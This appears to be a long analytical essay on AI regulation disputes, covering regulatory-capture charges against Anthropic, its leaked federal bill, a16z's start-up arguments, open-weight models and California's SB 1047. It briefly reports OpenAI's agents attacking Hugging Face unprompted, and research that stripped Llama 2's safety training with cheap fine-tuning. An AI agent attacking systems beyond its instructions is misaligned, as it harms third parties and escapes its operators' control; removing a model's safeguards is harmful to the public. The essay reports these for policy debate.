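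Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone, and compared them to labels on food and medicine. The quarrel was probably about SB 53, a transparency law that California's governor had signed two weeks earlier. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly.

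SB 53 is a poor example of the capture that Sacks had in mind. In Stigler's account, an established firm wants rules that keep small competitors out. The California law requires a published safety plan only from companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei said that Anthropic had not supported it until it exempted smaller companies. Anthropic did have a different advantage because it already published such a plan, so complying would cost it little, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published theirs.

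Sacks soon changed the accusation. When LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys", Sacks answered that the real issue was its agenda to bring in "Woke AI" through Democratic states. That complaint is about politics and has little to do with shutting out competitors. 404 Media thought the argument about fear would have been more convincing from people who did not have business interests and the president's ear. But having interests at stake doesn't make either Sacks or Anthropic wrong.

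In August 2026, on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said that, according to several people he trusted, Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks then pointed out that Amodei had not addressed the remark himself (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). The claim doesn't prove much either way, because Baker heard about the remark second-hand and the company denies it.

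Amodei answered the general charge by writing that whether regulation leads to capture depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported do not apply to companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed the cost of computing. Sacks replied that any regulator would become a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. Kahn answers that food-safety rules probably favour the big chains, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

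Baker also complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and fed opposition to new data centres, which made business difficult for AI companies. If he is right, that weakens the charge that the warnings are marketing but doesn't refute it, because the same warnings could impress a bank choosing software while alarming people who live beside a planned data centre.

### Was a resignation "orchestrated"?

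On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, put his audience at 100 million people within two days. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reported that the posts had 169 million views by 13 September.

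Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that his former colleague Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and he published his essay on pacing four days after Coxon resigned.

On 16 September, Sacks described the panic as a political ploy by the major companies and suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The timing is the best argument for his suspicion, but the content of the posts makes it unlikely. Coxon accused Anthropic of recklessness while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he probably gave up millions of dollars in equity by leaving. A company that wanted to look like the only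 safe developer would not have arranged that accusation or let its head of alignment research say that it had no plan.

### Testing Alexander's reply

Alexander's October 2026 essay is the fullest answer to all these accusations, which he calls "clearly false". He is not a neutral judge, since he helped write *AI 2027*. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

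His main evidence about outside experts is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half put the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey came from AI Impacts, a research group that has received much of its money from donors who worry about AI risk. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the median in the group's 2023 survey was 5% with one wording of the question and 10% with another, and worried researchers may be more likely to answer.

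But Alexander is using the survey to show that people with no AI company to protect share the fear, which doesn't require precise figures. He also cites Bengio and several people who left the industry. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start an alignment nonprofit. Daniel Kokotajlo left it in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which could have cost him $2 million. Alexander also counts Hinton as independent, which is a little generous, because Hinton had spent ten years at Google before he resigned in 2023 to speak freely. Alexander mentions that LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, but that doesn't refute LeCun's arguments, just as Anthropic's value doesn't refute Amodei's.

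This evidence disproves the claim that the companies invented the fear, but it doesn't rule out regulatory capture, because Yandle's model requires sincere Baptists. As more independent experts become worried, their worry becomes more useful to a company that wants a favourable law.

It is also well documented that Amodei and Altman were discussing the dangers of superhuman AI before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Alexander found a 62-page discussion from October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, in which Amodei debated how to prevent a disaster from superintelligence. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped competing AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. The New Yorker reported that a policy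 adviser Amodei hired that year proposed a coalition of AI labs under an international body. The adviser recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win.

So Amodei did not make up his fears to sell Claude or to win a favourable law. But a sincere, long-held belief can still become profitable. The capture charge is about the rules that companies ask for, and those have changed a good deal while the beliefs have stayed the same, as Altman's two visits to the Senate show.

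Safety warnings would be a risky way for an AI company to seek favorable regulation. Telling people that your product may kill them invites them to ban it, and Senator Sanders has proposed roughly that. A company could more safely gain an advantage through a technical clause that newspapers would ignore. But companies do make foolish plans, and a risky one can look attractive when the prize is a share of the world's most valuable industry. More importantly, capture does not require a plot, since the firms Stigler described only had to ask for rules that suited them, one at a time.

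Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already described how safety warnings could lead to regulatory capture even when they are sincere. He thinks Amodei believes what he says, but that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require every company to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. People who have spent years building a safety programme naturally think it is good and that others should adopt it. Karpf also doubts that the evaluators Amodei wants to place inside AI companies could stay independent.

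Karpf's argument is hard to disprove, though, because a critic can call a company self-serving for requesting rules it already follows and hypocritical for requesting rules it doesn't. It is better to judge a proposal by its terms. Unlike Sacks, Karpf wants the government to regulate more and to write the rules itself. Timothy Noah (2026) wants the same in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, where he calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

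### What would a self-serving law contain?

An industry can benefit by making regulation strict enough to keep out competitors, as the airlines did, or too weak to be a nuisance. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss call the second strategy "corrosive capture".

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy specialists about regulatory capture in the United States. In 15 of the interviews, the specialists mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials discuss. This gives Sacks some support, since public warnings from chief executives are a way to set the agenda. But the specialists mainly feared that the industry's influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others, rather than to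 the "regulatory frenzy" Sacks describes.

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft is a much better test than speeches, because it shows what a company asks for when it does not expect the public to be reading. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describe the bill's terms, which the table compares with what a company might want in each case.

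| Issue | To keep out competitors | To keep regulation weak | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Start-ups as well as large firms | As few as possible | Frontier developers |
| Power to block a model | Every model needs approval first | The government can rarely use it | Needs a court order and an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
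| Who pays the evaluators | Each company, at a high price | Each company, at a low price | The company may pay, if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Standards for the evaluators | Strict ones, based on the large firms' own practice | None | None; evaluators certify themselves |
| State safety laws | A strict federal law may replace them | A weak federal law replaces them | The federal law overrides those on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

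The draft has little in common with the law that Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking. It would not require start-ups to get a licence, and a cheap evaluation would not drive anybody out of business. It looks much more like corrosive capture. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI pointed out that, without licensing, the evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Accountants face the same problem when all their clients can go elsewhere.

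The provisions on blocking a model are weaker still. The court would owe no deference to the government or the evaluators. It would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not require it to consider the harm of releasing the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who made this point, said the bill left him "viscerally angry". He thinks it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, because state courts and legislatures could no longer suspend a model over catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress.

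Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, called for "regulatory authority with teeth" and for governments and industry to set standards for evaluators. The draft left out the standards and most of the enforcement powers.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement defending the draft from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government. Cimino said the draft was meant for discussion and left out things Anthropic would like to see in law, including the newest ideas on pacing. He said its damage thresholds came directly from California's laws. He also said that some members of Congress would pass an AI law only if it also limited regulation, and that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse. He admitted that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough"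 and promised to revise it.

Some of this is fair. Hashim harshly criticizes the draft but still prefers its provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research to those of its main rival, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. But when a company starts negotiations with a weak text, negotiation is likely to weaken it further.

Anthropic also had a reason beyond greed to fear the government. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on its Fable model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public, according to LawAI. After that, Anthropic might well want a judge to check the department's power, whatever it thinks about its competitors. Mowshowitz takes the danger of government abuse seriously but still concludes that Anthropic put its business interests first. He would let the government take a model down immediately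 and leave the court challenge for afterwards, because some AI mistakes may be irreversible.

Fear of an unpredictable government and desire for profit would lead to much the same clauses, and the public would be weakly protected either way. Mostly it was safety advocates, the Baptists of Andreessen's story, who exposed those clauses. He expected them to serve as cover for the bootleggers, but they read the clauses closely and objected within days.

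The FRONTIER Act addresses some of their objections. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the Act would require evaluators to be licensed and would count the loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody was harmed. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would have to report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the companies they audit.

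## Would safety rules crush start-ups and open models?

A safety law can hurt small companies even if no large company helped write it. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has based much of its AI policy on this point, which is the best economic argument against regulating AI developers.

### One bill for everyone

Each regulated company has to read the law, write the safety plan, keep records and deal with the auditor. Much of this takes about as long at a company with ten employees as at one with ten thousand. The cost is tiny relative to the large company's sales, but the small company hires a lawyer instead of an engineer, and its product gets worse or more expensive. Investors expect this and put their money elsewhere, so fewer companies enter the market and customers have fewer choices.

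Suppose that compliance costs every firm $1 million a year.

| Firm's annual revenue | Share of revenue, if the law covers everyone | Share of revenue, if the law exempts firms up to $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 20% | Nothing |
| Just over $500 million | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $68 billion ($17 billion a quarter) | 0.0015% | 0.0015% |

The smallest firm would lose a fifth of its revenue, which is probably more than its profit. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

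Actual compliance costs vary more than this, because a company with twenty models has more to test than a company with one. But hiring a lawyer is a large expense for a firm without one. Matt Perault, who leads AI policy at a16z, says in the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges* that some companies in a16z's portfolio might not have a general counsel, let alone a policy team.

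An exemption for small firms removes most of the problem. The $5 million firm pays nothing while its largest competitors pay, which gives it a slight advantage. Even a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* proposes a disclosure rule that would exempt less powerful models.

Some costs remain. Investors take into account that a legislature can lower the threshold later. a16z's funds last 10 to 20 years, and the firm invests in small companies hoping they will become enormous, so it also cares about the rules for enormous companies. That interest is real, but a start-up that reaches $500 million in revenue can afford a $1 million cost.

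A law can also affect exempt companies through their suppliers. Most AI start-ups pay to use another company's frontier models instead of training their own. If a law delays a new model by two months, these start-ups also wait two months. If it requires the developer to check its customers, they have to pass the checks.

The threshold gives firms a reason to stay below it. A firm that grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue would take on duties costing $1 million, or half of its extra revenue. French labour law also adds duties at 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found an unusually large number of firms just below that size. A fast-growing AI company would be unlikely to stop growing to save 0.2% of its revenue, though it might if the duties cost fifty times as much.

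### Should the law regulate use or development?

In 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz called start-ups "Little Tech" and promised to back politicians who support start-ups and oppose those who do not. They argue that successful companies "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by helping to write rules that newcomers cannot meet. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that their firm wants the government to leave AI alone because it has invested in many AI start-ups. That could be true even if their argument about successful companies is also correct.

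The programme's main principle is that the law should regulate how people use AI, not how developers build it. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues that the law punishes people who attack someone with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers. Likewise, the US government let the internet grow without regulating TCP/IP, the protocol computers use to exchange data, and went after people who broke the law online. He wants prosecutors to apply existing fraud, civil rights and consumer protection laws to AI, and to have the money and technical training to do it.

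This approach targets conduct that hurts people, leaves harmless research alone, and spares lawmakers from guessing which kinds of mathematics will turn out to be dangerous. It works well against fraud, because victims can complain and the police can find the fraudster.

a16z's later *Roadmap* goes further than the maxim, suggesting that a federal office test models for dangerous abilities, including help with biological attacks and evading human control. It would also have developers publish "AI model facts", such as who built the model, when it came out, what it is for and which languages it supports. The public could not learn from these facts whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The *Roadmap* also doesn't propose giving anyone the power to hold back a model that fails a test.

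That omission matters because some harms cannot be undone. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, and six months later someone finds that the model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The state may be able to prosecute the amateur, but it cannot retrieve the copies people have already downloaded. For this reason, governments regulate the manufacture of medicines and explosives without waiting for injuries.

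The maxim also depends on there being a user to punish. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. A court might hold the company responsible, but only a rule about development could have required better containment beforehand.

Andreessen argues that containing AI is hopeless. In his 2023 essay for a16z, he called it "the easiest material in the world to come by – math and code", and wrote that stopping its spread might take a world government monitoring every computer. He is right about small models, which hobbyists can build at home. But training a frontier model takes data centres that only a few companies can afford, and a government can inspect those without monitoring personal computers. Oversight through such inspections will get harder as the cost of training a model of any given ability falls.

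### Would you publish the Manhattan Project?

In March 2024, just after Andreessen accused the venture investor Vinod Khosla of lobbying to ban open-source AI, Khosla asked him on X, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" Confino (2024), in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*, points out that Khosla's firm had put $50 million into OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed.

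Andreessen replied that the Manhattan Project had security vetting, constant surveillance and armed guards, whereas OpenAI had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". He assumed, without offering evidence, that China was downloading American AI research every night. He also called the comparison absurd because "AI isn't nukes, it's math". His point about theft is good, since keeping a model secret protects nobody once a hostile government has stolen it. But it supports better security just as much, and Khosla, who also did not want AI development to slow down, agreed that the government should help provide that security.

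LeCun joined the exchange to complain that people were lobbying governments to ban or limit open AI, some of them by invoking "the fantasy of existential risk". He supports openness mostly because he expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and he does not want a few companies to control that information.

Later that year, Zuckerberg defended open models on security grounds, arguing that open software has historically been safer because many people can look for its faults. He also expected governments and large companies to keep criminals in check, since they would have similar models and more computing power. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Time that not all large actors are benevolent, and that authoritarian states would probably use the models to hold on to power.

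Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told a congressional committee in 2023 that openness prevents black-box systems and makes companies more accountable. He also supports The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models. Hugging Face's business depends on hosting these models. A closed laboratory's agents have since attacked the company.

That attack supports both sides. OpenAI had kept the model to itself and the attack still happened, so keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe. But the agents ran on computers that OpenAI controlled and could shut down, which nobody could do with a model whose weights were on thousands of private machines.

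### The letter of July 2026

The dispute resurfaced when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. US officials considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). In response, technology companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July that urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Microsoft, which hosts the letter, counts more than 270 signers, including a16z, Meta, Nvidia and Hugging Face.

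The signers argue that open weights let a hospital or a start-up adapt a good model without training one from scratch or depending on a single supplier, and that the resulting competition lowers prices. They also say defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find weaknesses first. But they concede that a developer loses control of published weights, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

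Most of the signers would profit from more open models. Nvidia would sell more chips, cloud companies would rent out more computers, and start-ups would get cheap models to build on. Developers of closed models would gain from stricter scrutiny of open ones, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted two days before the letter's date. Yet OpenAI and Google signed it too. Anthropic became the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

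Amodei replied in a statement for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but would not stop terrorists, who are unlikely to be covered by such a rule. He wants mandatory testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and welcomes proposals to exempt weaker models built by start-ups and universities.

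Neither side is asking for a general ban, and both accept exemptions. They disagree about whether spreading a capability helps defenders as much as attackers. The *Roadmap* asserts that AI adds no new risk in cyber conflict because it strengthens both attackers and defenders. That is plausible for software, where a defender with the same model can find a flaw and fix it, as long as customers install the fix. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where a capable model might let many more people design a virus, but a vaccine would still need trials, factories and a way to reach billions of people. He expects the defence to take years even in the best case.

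It is also unclear whether a model's safeguards can survive its publication. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) tried to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 models by training them further on one graphics chip, with a budget under $200. The largest model then refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in their two tests.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had more success by instead filtering material about biological threats out of the training data. Their models, with about 7 billion parameters, resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such material. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and nobody knows how well filtering works for a frontier model, which may be able to reason its way to the missing facts. These results favour testing models before publication, since some may be safe enough to publish and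 others may not.

### Meta's changes of mind

Meta's record shows that a company's view of openness can depend on its market position. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", according to Fortune (2025). In July 2025 he suggested that Meta would be careful about what it open-sourced. Late that year the company turned to a closed model, Spark, to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Egypt Independent's *Meta just picked a side in a big debate over the future of AI* (2026).

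In August 2026 Zuckerberg changed course again, releasing small open models called Muse Glimmer and a 6,500-word essay. He argued that a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others', so everyone should have one of their own. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta may also have been trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of its rivals'. A company that is behind gives up less by publishing its work and takes customers from the leaders. Zuckerberg's argument could still be right, but this possible motive makes it hard to predict whether Meta would publish its best model if that model were ahead of its rivals'.

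On 15 October Meta published the weights of its most capable open model so far, which can run on two desktop computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open* (2026) describes additional safety training and an evaluation against the company's own thresholds for severe risks. It also advertises how easily developers can customise the model, and Lermen and colleagues used one form of customisation, further training, to strip the safeguards from Llama 2. Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026). This provides some outside oversight, but the board's approval power cannot help after a mistaken release.

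### What Europe's rules have cost

The best measurements of how technology regulation affects small firms come from studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) compared venture investment in European and American technology companies before and after that date. Relative to the American companies, the European ones made 17.6% fewer deals a week, and the average deal raised 39.6% less. The comparison assumes that the two markets would otherwise have moved together, so an American boom unrelated to the law would make the law look more harmful than it was. The paper also came out within six months of the law's start, when investors may just have been waiting to see how regulators would apply it.

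Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that about a third of the apps disappeared, which they attribute to the GDPR, and that the number of new apps entering the store fell by half. The drop in new apps is more worrying, because many of the apps that vanished may have had few users, whereas nobody can know which useful apps were never written.

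Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied the outside companies that supply more than 27,000 websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, the websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and the market became 17% more concentrated. This is similar to what a16z predicts for AI regulation.

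These studies show that a broad law can hurt small firms and help large ones, but their percentages do not apply to frontier safety laws. The GDPR covers almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, with no general exemption for low revenue. It also restricted data that many apps and advertisers depended on. A law that makes the largest AI developers publish safety plans places no such restriction on start-ups. The three studies also do not measure how much privacy people gained, so they cannot be used to judge whether the GDPR's benefits outweighed its harms.

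The EU's AI Act is a closer comparison, but its best-known cost figures are forecasts from 2021, before the law existed. The European Commission estimated that a high-risk system worth €170,000, such as software for screening job applicants, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify. A company without a quality management system might have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up.

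Using such figures, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the act, calculated that a business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. That is 4% of its turnover, or 40% of its profit at a 10% profit margin. The think tank estimated that the act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's cost study objected that the think tank had applied the highest estimates far too widely. They said that many companies already did some of the required work and that only 5 to 15% of AI systems were likely to count as high-risk.

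The AI Act is also a problem for the a16z maxim. The Act's high-risk rules depend largely on what people use AI for, such as hiring or lending, and start-ups mostly build products for particular uses. Few start-ups try to develop frontier models, so regulating use can cost them more than regulating frontier development. Perault could fairly answer that he wants to punish harmful conduct, not make companies file paperwork before they sell anything.

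European executives have twice campaigned against the act. In June 2023 more than 150 of them, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, signed an open letter warning that the draft would endanger Europe's competitiveness. LeCun also signed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. That November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules by up to 16 months. Most of these signers ran large companies, which is some evidence against the idea that big firms welcome regulation because it crushes small ones. But many of them would be buying AI rather than selling it, so they had no position as AI developers to protect.

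The first American frontier AI law, California's, took effect only in January 2026, so it is too early for a before-and-after study of such laws. Nine months later, Meta released Muse Spark Open, the most capable American open model, so the law did not prevent that release. A better test will be whether a much poorer company can release a comparable model.

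## How did these arguments fare in the fight over California's AI safety bills?

In 2024 investors and executives applied these arguments to a specific bill, SB 1047, so readers can compare their claims with its text. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February, and the state senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. After many amendments, the assembly passed it 49 to 15 in late August and the senate 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

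### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the finished model further, took on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and cost more than $10 million.

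Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a plan for testing it and limiting its risks. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and it could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that an AI system committed with little human supervision. From 2026 an outside auditor would check the developer every year, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

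The developer judged the risk itself and no official had to approve the release, so this was not licensing. But the attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules, seeking penalties, damages or a court order to stop. For a model trained on $200 million of computing, the penalty could reach $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

Wiener had narrowed the bill a good deal by then. The version that the senate passed in May also covered any model that performed as well as one trained with 10²⁶ calculations in 2024, so it would have covered cheaper models each year. In June he replaced that clause with the $100 million minimum. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, lists the last large set of changes. Calvin worked at the time for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill.

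| Provision | July 2024 | As passed in August |
|---|---|---|
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil liability only |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases |
| Civil penalties | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
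| Fine-tuning | No minimum cost | Duties only above $10 million |
| Shutdown | Unclear for models already published | Only models that the developer controls |

### Who fought over it

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups, led the public campaign against the bill. a16z launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also opposed the bill. a16z is an investor in Li's start-up, World Labs. Meta, Google and OpenAI wrote to Wiener with objections.

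Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks supported SB-1047. Hendrycks's nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the effective altruism movement. Hendrycks also advised Elon Musk's company xAI, according to *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024). After critics pointed out that he had co-founded a firm that tests AI models for safety and might profit from compulsory audits, he gave up his stake.

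Musk supported the bill in late August, writing that it was "a tough call" but that California should "probably" pass it (Fortune, 2024). His own company, xAI, was also building large models, so the law would have applied to it as well as to OpenAI, which he was suing.

These positions fit poorly with the theory of regulatory capture. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, the a16z partner Midha (2024) called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" that would let large technology companies shape the rules to their advantage. Yet three of the companies that would supposedly have benefited were trying to stop it, and Anthropic withheld its support until Wiener had weakened it. The bill might still have hurt small companies more than large ones, but the large ones evidently did not think that advantage was worth the burden.

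### Could developers have gone to prison?

Y Combinator made the most alarming claim, warning in a letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The claim had some basis, because until August the bill required a senior officer of each covered company to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying.

In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) called the claim "categorically false". He wrote that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not count.

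a16z (2024) replied a month later, conceding that he was generally correct about perjury but saying he had overlooked that the officer would have to swear to the size of harms that had not happened and to the chance that the safety plan would fail. Someone who left out an unlikely disaster might fear prosecution if it then occurred. Lawyers would therefore advise listing every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates useless. A start-up critic quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* also accepted perjury liability for statements about the past but not for forecasts.

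That criticism of the drafting is reasonable, but Y Combinator told founders something very different. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that a California court can convict only someone who knew that the statement was false, and that prosecutors seldom bring such cases. A founder who failed to foresee a misuse would not have knowingly made a false statement. After the August amendments, the bill created no new crime, so the claim no longer had any basis.

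Midha also claimed that developers would have to prove that nobody could possibly use their models for the listed harms, and asked how anyone could prove a negative. But the bill required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than "full certainty or practical certainty". a16z's chief legal officer quoted that definition in the firm's August letter and complained instead that nothing explained how much less than certainty would be enough.

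This was the better objection, and several people who knew the technology shared it. Ng said he would struggle to know how to comply. Meta told Wiener that he was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because nobody had agreed on how to test a model for such dangers (the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). Replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" let judges draw on centuries of precedent, though none of it concerned AI models. Brookings expected the change to make the law more certain but less rigorous about safety.

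### Would it have banned open models?

No clause in any version of the bill banned open-weight models. The claim that it would ban them rested at first on the shutdown rule, which opponents called a "kill switch". If the rule applied to copies that people had already downloaded, a company could comply only by never publishing a model's weights.

Wiener answered that the rule covered only models in the developer's control. a16z replied, correctly, that the text did not quite say so. In the June and July versions, the words "controlled by a developer" applied to copies and modified versions of a covered model but not to the covered model itself. Brookings, which is critical of the opponents elsewhere, calls this passage ambiguous. The August amendments added the missing words.

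A more serious remaining problem was that the bill could discourage developers from releasing open-weight models. In Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, the journalist Timothy Lee gave the example of Meta's Llama models, whose safeguards users can remove by fine-tuning. Because the bill also made developers responsible for modified versions, he argued, a cautious lawyer at Meta might advise against publishing any model above the bill's threshold. Lee compared this to making truck manufacturers certify that nobody would turn a truck into a bomb. He also doubted that a court would let Meta argue that its model had helped defenders more than attackers.

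Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, accepted the consequence: "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped." The disagreement is about how dangerous the models are. Lee's cautious lawyer would be giving good advice if a published model really could help an amateur cause mass casualties. Otherwise, the law would have deprived start-ups of a useful free model without making anyone safer.

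The amendments reduced this burden but did not remove it. A developer would be responsible for a harm only if its model had materially contributed to it, and anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning would have duties of their own. Every open model at the time also fell below the bill's computing threshold. The largest, Llama 3.1, was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, less than half the limit, though Lee expected Meta's next generation of models to exceed it.

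Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), all of which develop or distribute open software, were less critical of the bill than a16z. They supported its goals and asked Wiener to change it so that it would not harm open-source work.

### Did it cover start-ups?

Wiener said it did not, because a start-up does not spend $100 million on training one model. a16z answered that early-stage AI companies "routinely" did. As evidence, it cited start-ups that had raised well over $100 million, but that money has to pay for staff, offices and many training runs.

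The firm also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. According to Brookings, this misreads the definition of a developer, which included only those who did the original training or a very large amount of fine-tuning. Before August, the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, but a developer still had to use at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to qualify. Lee put the price of 10²⁶ calculations at roughly $100 million, so reaching the fine-tuning threshold would have cost about $30 million.

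a16z made another slip when it warned that the law would soon spread. It counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, but that limit was for fine-tuning. The limit for a new model was more than three times higher, and Wiener said that no publicly released model had reached it.

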